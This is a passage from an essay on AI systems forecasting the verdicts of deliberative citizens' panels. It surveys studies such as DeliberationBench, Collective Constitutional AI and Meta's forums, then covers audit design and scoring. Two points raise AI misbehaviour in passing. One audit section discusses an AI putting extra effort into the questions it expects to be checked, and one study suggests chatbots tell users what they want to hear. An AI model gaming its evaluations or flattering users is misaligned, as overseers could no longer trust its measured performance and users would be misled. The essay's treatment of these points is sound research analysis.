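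The scores came from another model that estimates how much each participant would agree, and Jarrett and colleagues note that real people still need to check them. The digital representatives also stood in for participants at only one step, after the participants had written their opinions. The results show that a model can predict what a person would probably say next, given a paragraph in that person's own words, but not that it could predict a change of mind.

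### Extrapolating from quick judgments

Training an AI to predict considered judgments directly would take many examples, which are expensive to collect. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, points out that if each judgment takes five hours of research and discussion, a developer has to pay for five hours of work for each training example. Ought and researchers at Oxford therefore tried combining a few slow judgments with many quick ones.

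*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which volunteers gave probabilities for two kinds of statement. Some were comparisons that called for rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were claims by politicians, which the volunteers could research online. For the calculations, people answered within 15 seconds, could revise for another minute, and then had three more minutes before their final answer. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments.

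The researchers tested how well various algorithms could predict people's final answers. They hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms to see how well the quick judgments could make up for the missing ones. The scores below are mean squared errors, so lower is better. They measure the distance from the person's final answer, not from the truth.

| | Calculations | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
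| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all the slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, trained with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Given about 3% of the slow judgments, the best algorithms kept roughly two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%. If panels worked the same way, a developer could train a forecaster mostly on cheap surveys and hold relatively few panels.

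Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. People's slow judgments differed so little from their quick ones that a quick answer was often a good prediction of the slow one. The researchers also couldn't separate real differences between people from noise, since half of the participants answered five questions or fewer. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms learned almost nothing from the text of the questions, and one of the two best algorithms used neither the text nor information about who was answering.

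An algorithm like that needs other people's answers to the same question, so it can't forecast answers to a question nobody has answered yet. This weakness is probably the easiest to fix, because today's language models understand questions far better than the models of 2018 did. But because quick and slow judgments are similar, an AI trained on panel results may still learn only to repeat the first survey, unless its training set includes plenty of questions on which deliberation changed people's minds.

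### Conversations with a chatbot as a cheap substitute

The more recent *DeliberationBench* offers a much better source of easily obtained judgments, although its aim was different. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied whether chatbots influence people's opinions in a good or a bad way, using deliberative polls as the standard. They argued that if people who talk to a chatbot change their views much as people do in a deliberative poll, that is some reason to consider the chatbot's influence acceptable.

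The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbots. One proposal, similar to the earlier example about undisclosed chatbot help, concerns whether people may use a chatbot in their relationships with others who don't know an AI is involved. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

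The conversations tended to raise support for proposals where the polls had raised it, and to lower support where the polls had lowered it. The association was statistically significant for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no clear association among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some considerably more than others.

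The spread of opinion changed differently after the conversations than after the polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the polls had reduced the standard deviation by 0.13, while the conversations increased it by about 0.1, though this rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which strangers with opposing views are less likely to do, but did not test this.

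DeliberationBench tests forecasting only indirectly, because it measured how people's opinions changed after they talked to an AI and didn't ask the AI to predict anything. A significant association between those changes and the changes in the polls doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be. The changes after AI conversations could match the direction of the polls somewhat more often than not and still predict the final percentages worse than the no-change baseline. The polls also took place before the study, so the models may have read about the results, which could have influenced the arguments they made.

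Researchers could turn the data into a real forecast fairly easily. They would fit the equation

change in the panel = a + b × change after the conversations

to three of the polls and use it to predict the fourth. If panels typically moved twice as far as chatbot users did, b would be about 2, and a 3-point rise after the conversations would imply a 6-point rise in the panel, plus a. Setting a and b to 0 gives the no-change baseline, so the comparison would show directly whether the conversations add anything. The method would be cheap, too. Each topic in DeliberationBench needed only about 340 people for a single short online session.

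### Asking for the result directly

A model can forecast a panel's verdict directly, without simulating its members, and evidence from ordinary polls suggests that this may work better. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that a language model estimated public opinion better when asked for the whole distribution of answers than when asked to answer as one individual at a time. The size of the errors also varied predictably between questions and demographic groups, so pollsters could rely on the model where it is usually accurate and survey people where it is not.

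Those were opinions that people already held. Predicting a panel's final survey also requires predicting how deliberation will change them, and there seem to be no direct forecasts of that. Language models can already give probabilities for future events, and in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) they revised their forecasts after reading two other forecasters' analyses. But a good record on ordinary questions about the future would not show that a model can predict how citizens change their minds.

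The Shin-Kori poll shows why past panels can't test a model's forecasting ability. If asked today for the probability that the panel would recommend resuming construction, any of the six models might well give 99%. Its squared error would be 0.0001, which is nearly perfect, but the score would show only that the result was in its training data. The same six models got the answer wrong when they had to reach it by role-playing the panel's members.

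### The missing experiment

The most convincing test would use deliberative polls that have not happened yet. Organisers would settle the protocol, questions and briefing in advance, as in the example poll on chatbot messages. For every question, the AI would forecast the final percentages, including the undecided, and give the probability of a majority. Someone independent would keep the forecasts secret until the final survey so that they could not influence the participants or moderators.

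The AI should forecast each poll more than once, because what it knows at the time determines what a good score means:

| When the AI makes the forecast | What it has | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first survey | The protocol, questions and briefing | It can predict current opinion and the effect of deliberation, taken together |
| After the first survey | The first results as well | It can predict the effect of deliberation |
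| After the discussions, before the final survey | Transcripts as well | It can tell from a discussion how opinions have moved |

The middle forecast is the most informative. An AI that does well only on the last forecast can interpret deliberation but can't predict it, so it would be of little use when no panel meets.

An AI should also at least beat the no-change baseline, with the undecided divided between the sides, and the simple rule that large initial majorities are more likely to hold than narrow ones. Political scientists who have run such polls should make forecasts too for comparison, since nobody knows how well experts can do this. If neither the experts nor the AI can beat the baseline, the task may just be very hard, but if only the AI fails, it lacks some knowledge or skill that the experts have.

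Rather than wait for a new poll, a developer could test an older model on a poll held after its training data ends. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a suitable one from October 2025. The poll had control groups and brought together 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. A model trained only on text from before that month cannot have seen the results.

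In a test like this, the model must not have web access, and testers need a copy that has not been updated. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so models that anyone can download are a safer choice. Testers should also settle on the instructions before they see any results. Otherwise they could try twenty versions and report only the one that happened to do best.

Other precautions are weaker. Asking a model whether it remembers a result catches obvious cases, but a model that can't give the figure may still have been trained on commentary about which way opinion moved. Changing the names, as in the Shin-Kori study, doesn't hide a question that only one country has put to a panel, and it removes facts that a forecaster would legitimately use.

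Unpublished results are more promising for testing forecasts. Hewitt and colleagues could break down the America in One Room results only by party, because the figures for other groups are unpublished. The organisers could ask an AI to predict how opinions changed among, say, renters or people over 65, and score its answers privately. A model that had read the published totals would still have an advantage, so the fair baseline would assume that each group's opinions changed as much as the whole panel's.

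## What have experiments in writing AI rules with the public shown?

Since 2022 several AI companies have asked members of the public how AI should behave. These exercises are the closest thing to existing panel verdicts on normative questions about AI, so they are natural material for testing a forecaster. They differ greatly in how much deliberation they involved:

| Exercise | Who took part | How they reached their answers | What came out |
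|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Voted on one another's statements | Principles for training a model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot answers and gave reasons, each working alone | Proposed changes to OpenAI's rules |
| Meta's forums with Stanford, 2022 to 2024 | 887 to about 6,500 people per forum | Deliberative poll | Support for each proposal, before and after |
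| Six companies with Stanford, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Deliberative poll | Priorities for AI agents |

Only the deliberative polls produced a panel's verdict in the sense used here. The other two measured opinions that people already held or formed on the spot, which are probably easier to forecast than a panel's verdict.

### A constitution written by vote

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing the better of two possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways of giving the public a say over technology, to train a model on principles from the public instead.

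For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of Americans that matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They saw instructions and some example statements, but received no briefing on the arguments and did not talk to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

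The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with an email account does, so the statement would now be relevant.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used Polis's "group-aware consensus". Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. A statement's score is

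P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would have failed even if the first group were twice as large as the second, which would put overall agreement at 83%. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups would also have failed narrowly, with a score of 0.7225.

A statement needed at least 72% agreement in each group to pass, so the rule was stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) implies by describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to find. The score also depends on the number of groups. With three, 85% agreement in each would give only 0.61.

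The researchers also set the cut-off for including the public's statements. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas from those too. This made the two models easier to compare, but Anthropic's document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, balanced information and access for people with disabilities. They described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

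Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions tested | – |
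| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | – |

Huang and colleagues think the public model matched political opinions less closely because it more often declined to give an opinion, whereas the survey respondents it was compared with had mostly given one.

Raters also compared how harmless the models were. The scores differed by a small amount, 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought safer.

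The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it noticeably less capable. It provides little evidence of what the same people would have concluded after deliberating. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that tools built around short statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation.

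### Predicting the missing votes

An early test of an AI forecaster also used Polis. A large Polis conversation can have thousands of comments, but most participants vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the possible votes may be missing. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could predict the missing votes. The experiments mainly used a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents discussed how to improve the area.

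The researchers gave the model a participant's earlier votes and had it predict whether that person would agree with another comment. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, and in most cases it was at least 90% confident. Calibrated predictions that confident have an expected Brier score of at most 0.09. Even if the model had given a probability of 50% in all the remaining cases, its overall score would have been no worse than about 0.17, well below the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

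This is a good result, but some of the predictions may have been easy. If nearly everyone wants less traffic, a model can confidently predict that a particular resident does too. A fair baseline would predict each person's vote from everyone else's votes on the same comment, and calibration alone doesn't show whether the model would beat it. The model also had each person's own votes from the same conversation, which a forecaster won't have for a panel that organisers haven't yet recruited.

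Choices between policies seem to be harder to predict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models predicted which of two policies a person would prefer about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own party's policies, but were more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated participants. A panel forecaster with the same weakness would be least reliable for people outside those groups, whom selection by lottery is also supposed to include.

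Small and colleagues recommend using predicted votes "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them". They worry that the predictions would misrepresent people with unusual combinations of views, and that replacing participants with simulations would damage trust in the process.

### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of principles. It publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts for which the best response is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. All had to be able to read English.

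OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The ranker was meant to apply a document, not to predict the participants' rankings, but its 80% agreement with them would be a useful baseline. An AI meant to predict those rankings should do better. Part of the agreement may have come from the ranker's training, which included data on human preferences, so the figure doesn't show how well the document alone matches public opinion.

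OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec, then reviewed the changes internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to accept changes to the most fundamental rules. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the ways the company gets public feedback.

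The participants judged each response without discussing it or weighing wider consequences. OpenAI notes that someone might, for example, favour allowing erotica without having considered children's safety or users' emotional dependence. A briefing and a weekend of discussion would raise these points, and the verdict could easily change.

### Deliberative polls about AI

Meta's Community Forums come much closer to what a panel forecaster would have to predict. The December 2022 forum asked people in 32 countries how much responsibility the owners of virtual worlds have for preventing bullying and harassment in them. Meta reports 6,488 participants. It chose to focus on closed virtual spaces so that the results could guide products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform.

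The October 2023 forum was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people in control groups. The briefing covered 38 proposals. Participants met by video in small groups run by software, which prompted people who had not spoken. Goyal and colleagues report that each speaker had up to 45 seconds per turn.

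Recruitment and discussion took place separately in each country, so Chang and colleagues describe the forum as four independent deliberations. The table shows the share in favour of some of the proposals, before and after:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
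| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Stop a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role | 42% → 48% | 41% → 49% | 41% → 56% | 43% → 58% |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
| Let people use chatbots in relationships with others who don't know | 35% → 29% | 21% → 18% | 16% → 19% | 26% → 26% |

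In each country, between 52% and 67% of participants ended up opposing the last proposal, so a forecaster should probably doubt that the invented British poll on undisclosed help with messages would end in a yes. The forecaster shouldn't be certain, because the poll's question is about what the law should allow, and people may dislike something without wanting to ban it.

No option won a majority anywhere on the question of how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. In the United States, telling them with every response was the most popular option at first, but its support fell from 34% to 19%. Support for telling them once, when they register, rose from 30% to 39%, making it the most popular option.

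According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results helped designers decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style, and participants' concern for vulnerable users informed product strategy. The proposal closest to a neutral default was that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default". Support for it in the four countries was between 61% and 68% before deliberation and between 66% and 73% afterwards. If Meta relied on that result, an ordinary survey would have supported the same decision.

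Later forums moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a forum of 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, who broadly supported personalised AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a joint forum in November 2025, in which Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

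It is hard to tell what the companies did with the findings. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists them but names no resulting product change. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. A forum that only confirms a company's plans can still be valuable, but it provides no evidence that the company would follow a verdict it disliked.

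The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the group developed a round of its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations, in partnership with the 2025 forum. If the two shared some questions, comparing the answers would help show what deliberation adds. Panels have also considered governments' questions about AI. Besides the October 2025 American poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a deliberative poll in Taiwan on using AI to make information more trustworthy.

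### Would another sample have written the same rules?

Nobody repeated the Polis exercise with a second sample, but its figures suggest that doing so would have changed many individual principles. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements got about 139 votes, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. A consensus score based on so few votes has a standard error of about 0.05, so a statement whose true score was 0.75 would fall below the cut-off about 30% of the time. The cut-off was also close to the median score of 0.70, so a second sample could have moved many statements across it.

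The general content would probably be more stable, because participants often expressed the same idea in several statements. A second sample would very likely have asked for honesty and balance again. It is harder to say whether it would also have asked for adaptability to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues suggest that this principle could explain the particularly large reduction in disability bias.

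The 2023 Meta forum allows a better check, since four panels considered the same proposals with the same kind of briefing. Leaving aside the four options for how often a chatbot should identify itself, Chang and colleagues give the share in favour of 34 proposals in each country. Counting a proposal as approved if more than half of all participants favoured it:

| | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
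|---|---|---|
| Proposals with the same result in all four countries | 22 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| Agreement between pairs of countries | 81% | 88% |

Two panels from different countries thus agreed 88% of the time. Two from the same country would probably agree more often, all else equal, because their starting points would be more similar. But the four panels also shared a method, an agenda and a sponsor, so 88% is not a clean estimate of the repeatability limit for questions about AI.

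Deliberation brought the countries' verdicts closer together, which it had not done for the two Manchester juries on patient records. This was partly because fewer people answered "don't know", as usually happens after deliberation. In Germany, for example, support for standardised responses that don't rely on user data rose from 49% to 57%, while "don't know" fell from 11% to 5%.

All these samples may also overrepresent people who are unusually interested in technology. YouGov, the polling company that recruited for the 2023 forum, interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and only 9.4% of them went on to deliberate. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for an unusual interest in technology.

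### Could anyone have forecast the results?

Chang and colleagues compared the 2023 participants with a control group, and Hewitt and colleagues later compared the American participants with chatbot users, but neither comparison was a forecast.

A forecaster would have had to beat a baseline that assumes no change in opinion. Across 136 results, from 34 proposals in four countries, this baseline misses the final share by 5.7 points on average, about half its error on the American political questions examined earlier. It predicts the correct majority in 115 cases, or 85%, almost the same rate as before. This time the results cover the full set of items, with no selection of striking changes by the organisers.

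The results also offer new data for testing the simple rule from those American polls, which gives close initial majorities a 70% chance of surviving and larger ones 94%. All 21 reversals in the Meta forum were among the 65 results that started within 10 points of 50%. The rule's Brier score is 0.107, better than its 0.123 on the American polls, mainly because more of the Meta results started far from 50%. An AI forecasting the next forum should therefore have to beat this rule, which uses no information about chatbots.

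A better forecaster could have predicted some of the changes, because support moved in the same direction in all four countries on 15 of the 34 proposals, when random directions would produce about four. Support rose on 13 of the 15, so a forecaster who expected undecided people to become supporters would have got some of these right without understanding the arguments. That expectation would not have predicted the two consistent falls. Participants in every country became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, and less willing to let users interact with chatbots in any way they liked within the law.

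These results have been public since April 2024, and current models may have been trained on them, so future forums would make better tests. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said that more companies would join a 2026 forum on AI agents. Organisers could collect sealed forecasts before publishing any forum's results, at almost no extra cost.

### From principles to cases

Even a perfect forecast of whether the public will support a principle may not tell a developer what an AI should do, because people can support a general principle and reject some of its applications. At the 2023 forum, 64% of participants in Brazil agreed that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds. Only 38% agreed that informed users should be able to use them in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", and 78% wanted chatbots trained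 to limit conversations to friendly companionship.

Principles can also conflict. One example statement in the Polis exercise was that the AI should not say racist or sexist things, and another was that it should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content. Many people would agree with both, but a user who asks for a racist joke forces a choice between them. Participants voted on each statement separately, and Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model.

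The public's emphasis on objectivity had two different effects on the model trained on the public constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. But it declined to answer political questions more often than the other model did. Explaining the evidence and declining to answer are both reasonable ways to be objective, but the participants never said when the AI should give a verdict and when it should decline.

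OpenAI's Model Spec says that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and OpenAI notes that different readings of this sentence lead to different rankings of the same responses. The rankings also depend on which model interprets it. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make an assistant fairly harmless, while specific principles were better for steering the details of its behaviour. It also notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it.

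OpenAI's participants ranked concrete answers but didn't deliberate, while Meta's participants in 2023 deliberated but mostly considered general rules. Organisers could ask a deliberating panel to judge both rules and concrete cases. For instance, the panel could vote on a rule about undisclosed help and then on ten messages, from a spell-checked birthday greeting to a condolence letter written entirely by a chatbot. If its votes on the messages often contradicted its vote on the rule, developers would need forecasts about cases as well as rules.

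## How many real panels does it take to validate a forecaster?

An AI could forecast thousands of panels in an afternoon, but organisers can hold only a few, so nobody will check most of the forecasts. Paul Christiano's plan for checking an AI against a human overseer, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, deals with the same problem. Whenever the system needs a judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%. It consults the overseer, who can take weeks to answer, only if the coin lands heads. Either way, it predicts what the overseer would say if asked, and acts on the prediction.

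The overseer can be a group, and Christiano's extreme example is a "democracy-in-the-loop". It can also be slow, because the system doesn't wait for its answer. If 0.001% of judgments went to a panel, a system that made a million judgments a year would need about ten panels. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the idea, but nobody appears to have tried it with citizens' panels.

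Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of heads above zero. Overseers would otherwise get out of practice, and the predictor needs real answers to learn from. Outsiders also need real verdicts to tell whether the forecasts are any good.

### Why chance should choose the questions

In a random audit, organisers record the AI's forecast for every question on a list, then pick a few of the questions at random and convene a panel on each.

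Suppose the list has 1,000 questions. On 900 of them the public leans heavily one way, and the AI predicts 98% of the verdicts correctly. On the other 100 opinion is close, and it predicts 60% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%. A developer who tests it on 30 uncontroversial questions will find an accuracy of about 98%, and a critic who picks 30 disputed ones will find about 60%. Thirty questions drawn at random will include about three disputed ones. The accuracy on any one draw may be too high or too low, but the average over many draws will be about 94.2%, and nobody has to know beforehand which questions are difficult.

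Even honest people who pick test questions by hand can choose an unrepresentative set. They tend to pick subjects that are in the news or that a sponsor will pay for, and the AI may be better or worse at these than at the questions its users ask.

The draw has to come after the forecast, and the AI and its developers must be unable to predict it. Otherwise they could put far more effort into the questions that will be checked. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about a closely related design, quotes Christiano's argument that an unpredictable draw rules out "any noticeable difference" between the cases people check and the rest. The post also requires that the forecast not influence the answer used to score it, so organisers would have to keep the forecasts sealed until the panel reports.

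If a randomly drawn question embarrasses a sponsor, and the sponsor withdraws and the panel is cancelled, the remaining questions are no longer a random sample. The cautious remedy is to count every cancelled panel as an error by the forecaster.

In Christiano's scheme, the overseer's answers also train the AI, so it keeps changing. Each forecast is still a fair test if the AI makes it before the panel meets, but a record built up over two years covers several versions. A developer who wants to vouch for the current version needs enough audits of that version.

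### What a clean record shows

Suppose the AI calls the majority correctly in every audit. If its true error rate is e, the chance of n correct calls in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent audits without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

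After 30 audits with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate is still nearly 10%. For more than about 20 error-free audits, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of audits, so cutting it to a fifth takes five times as many panels. Getting the bound down to 5% takes 59 audits if the AI makes no errors, 93 if it makes one and 124 if it makes two.

But a clean record is often the wrong requirement, because two panels on the same question can reach different verdicts. In the earlier example, a panel of 150 sides with the public 89% of the time. On questions like that, even a forecaster that always predicted the public's considered opinion correctly would get through 30 audits without an error only about 3% of the time, so a developer who required a clean record would almost always reject it.

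A sensible pass mark lies between the no-change baseline's accuracy, about 85% on past polls, and the repeatability limit. Suppose the limit is 95%, and an AI passes if it makes at most four errors in 60 independent audits. The best possible forecaster would pass 82% of the time, while one that only matched the baseline would pass 4% of the time. If the limit is only 90%, the best possible forecaster would fail the same test nearly three-quarters of the time. Distinguishing a forecaster with 90% accuracy from one with 85% accuracy, with similar reliability, takes about 280 audits.

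Organisers therefore need a rough estimate of the limit before they set the mark, and they can get one only by using part of the budget to put some questions to two panels.

### Twenty questions in one poll

A weekend poll can ask dozens of questions, but they aren't dozens of independent tests of a forecaster, because the same people answer them all after reading the same briefing and hearing the same speakers. If the weekend makes participants unexpectedly wary of government spending, a forecaster will probably be wrong about baby bonds, tuition subsidies and several other proposals at once.

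The formula for the similarity of small groups applies here too. If organisers hold k polls with m questions each, and the forecaster's errors within a poll have a correlation of ρ, the results are worth about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 10 polls of 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, and the 200 results are worth about 30. The AI would have to get all 200 right to support the 9.5% bound, and a developer who treated them as independent would claim a bound of 1.5%.

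Adding questions to each poll hardly helps. If results within a poll have a correlation of 0.3, ten polls with 72 questions each, the number in the 2021 American climate poll, would produce 720 results worth about 32 independent ones. Ten polls can never be worth more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent results, however many questions they ask, but ten more polls would double the figure. By the same calculation, the 47 proposals in the Dallas poll were worth about three independent tests.

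The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and ten polls would be too few to measure it well. Organisers can do without it by averaging the scores within each poll and treating each average as one observation. With ten polls, the 95% interval is then the mean of the ten averages plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, because the sample is small.

Clustering also complicates the random draw. Twenty questions drawn from a long list might cover twenty different subjects, from chatbots to fishing quotas, and nobody can brief a panel on all of them in a weekend. Organisers would have to sort the list into topics and then draw whole topics. The audit would still be random, but a sample of ten topics can easily miss one where the AI does badly.

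### Scoring the probabilities

Counting correct calls wastes information, because a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast count the same. The Brier score uses the probabilities, but comparing a forecaster with the no-change baseline then requires probabilities for the baseline too. The simple rule from the American polls supplies them by giving large initial majorities a higher probability of holding than close ones.

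Suppose a proposal starts at 54% support, and the rule gives it a 70% chance of a final majority in favour. After reading the briefing, the AI predicts that the arguments against will persuade people, and forecasts 40%. If support ends at 47%, the rule's penalty is 0.49 and the AI's is 0.16, so the AI gains 0.33. If support ends above 50%, the rule's penalty is 0.09 and the AI's is 0.36, so the AI loses 0.27. If 40% is the true probability, the AI gains 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.09 on average, which is the square of the difference between the two forecasts.

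The usual summary is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the AI's score to the rule's. The rule scored 0.123 on the American polls, so an AI that scored 0.110 on the same questions would have a skill score of 11%. If pairs of panels disagree 19% of the time, the floor is about 0.097, and that AI would have achieved half of the possible improvement over the rule. A report on a forecaster should therefore give the rule's score and an estimate of the floor next to the AI's own score.

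Small gains like this are hard to establish. Suppose the AI departs from the rule as in the example on one question in seven and gives the rule's forecast on the others. Its average gain is about 0.013, but luck makes the gain vary widely between questions. Organisers would need about 500 independent results for an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. With 20 questions per poll and a correlation of 0.3, they would need nearly 170 polls, about as many as organisers have ever held.

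Forecasts of the final percentage are much more informative than forecasts of the majority, because they show how far each forecast missed as well as whether it picked the right side of 50%. Suppose an AI missed by 7 points on average on the American questions, against the baseline's 11, and the difference between their errors had a standard deviation of 8 points from question to question, which is a guess. About 25 independent results, or nine polls, would then be enough for the same test. The assumed improvement is generous, but percentages would be more informative even if it were smaller.

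Christiano suggests another comparison, which is to record the circumstances of a decision and then see whether an AI or a human better predicts what a long deliberation would conclude. If an official would otherwise decide alone, the official's guesses about the panel's verdict are a relevant benchmark. An AI could beat the official and still lose to the no-change baseline, in which case the developer should use a survey instead.

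### What the panels would cost

Organisers publish the costs of citizens' assemblies fairly often but rarely publish those of deliberative polls. In the OECD figures that Česnulaitytė compiled, the entry for deliberative polls is "no data".

The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America* reports that Helena raised about $3 million for the in-person poll in Dallas, or about $5,700 per participant. An online poll avoids the cost of flights and hotel rooms but still requires recruitment and briefing. Democracy Journal reports that recruiters for the 2023 online poll on democratic reform contacted 30,000 people over several months. It calls the process "expensive and immensely time-consuming" but gives no figure. The estimates below assume that an online poll costs $500,000, which is a guess.

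National assemblies vary widely in cost. Carnegie Endowment (2020) compares two climate assemblies that ran at about the same time. The British one had 108 members and a budget of £520,000, and the French one had 150 members and a budget of €5.4 million, or about €36,000 per member. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the British range at £150,000 to £750,000.

*Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025), a written answer from Ireland's head of government, gives official total costs of €1.50 million for the citizens' assembly on gender equality, €1.64 million for the one on drugs and €2.05 million for the one that ran from 2016 to 2018. The 2016–2018 assembly considered five topics, including abortion and climate change (Mc Donagh, *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*), so each topic cost about €410,000. Putting several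 topics to the same members saves on recruitment, but the members' shared leanings would then affect every topic.

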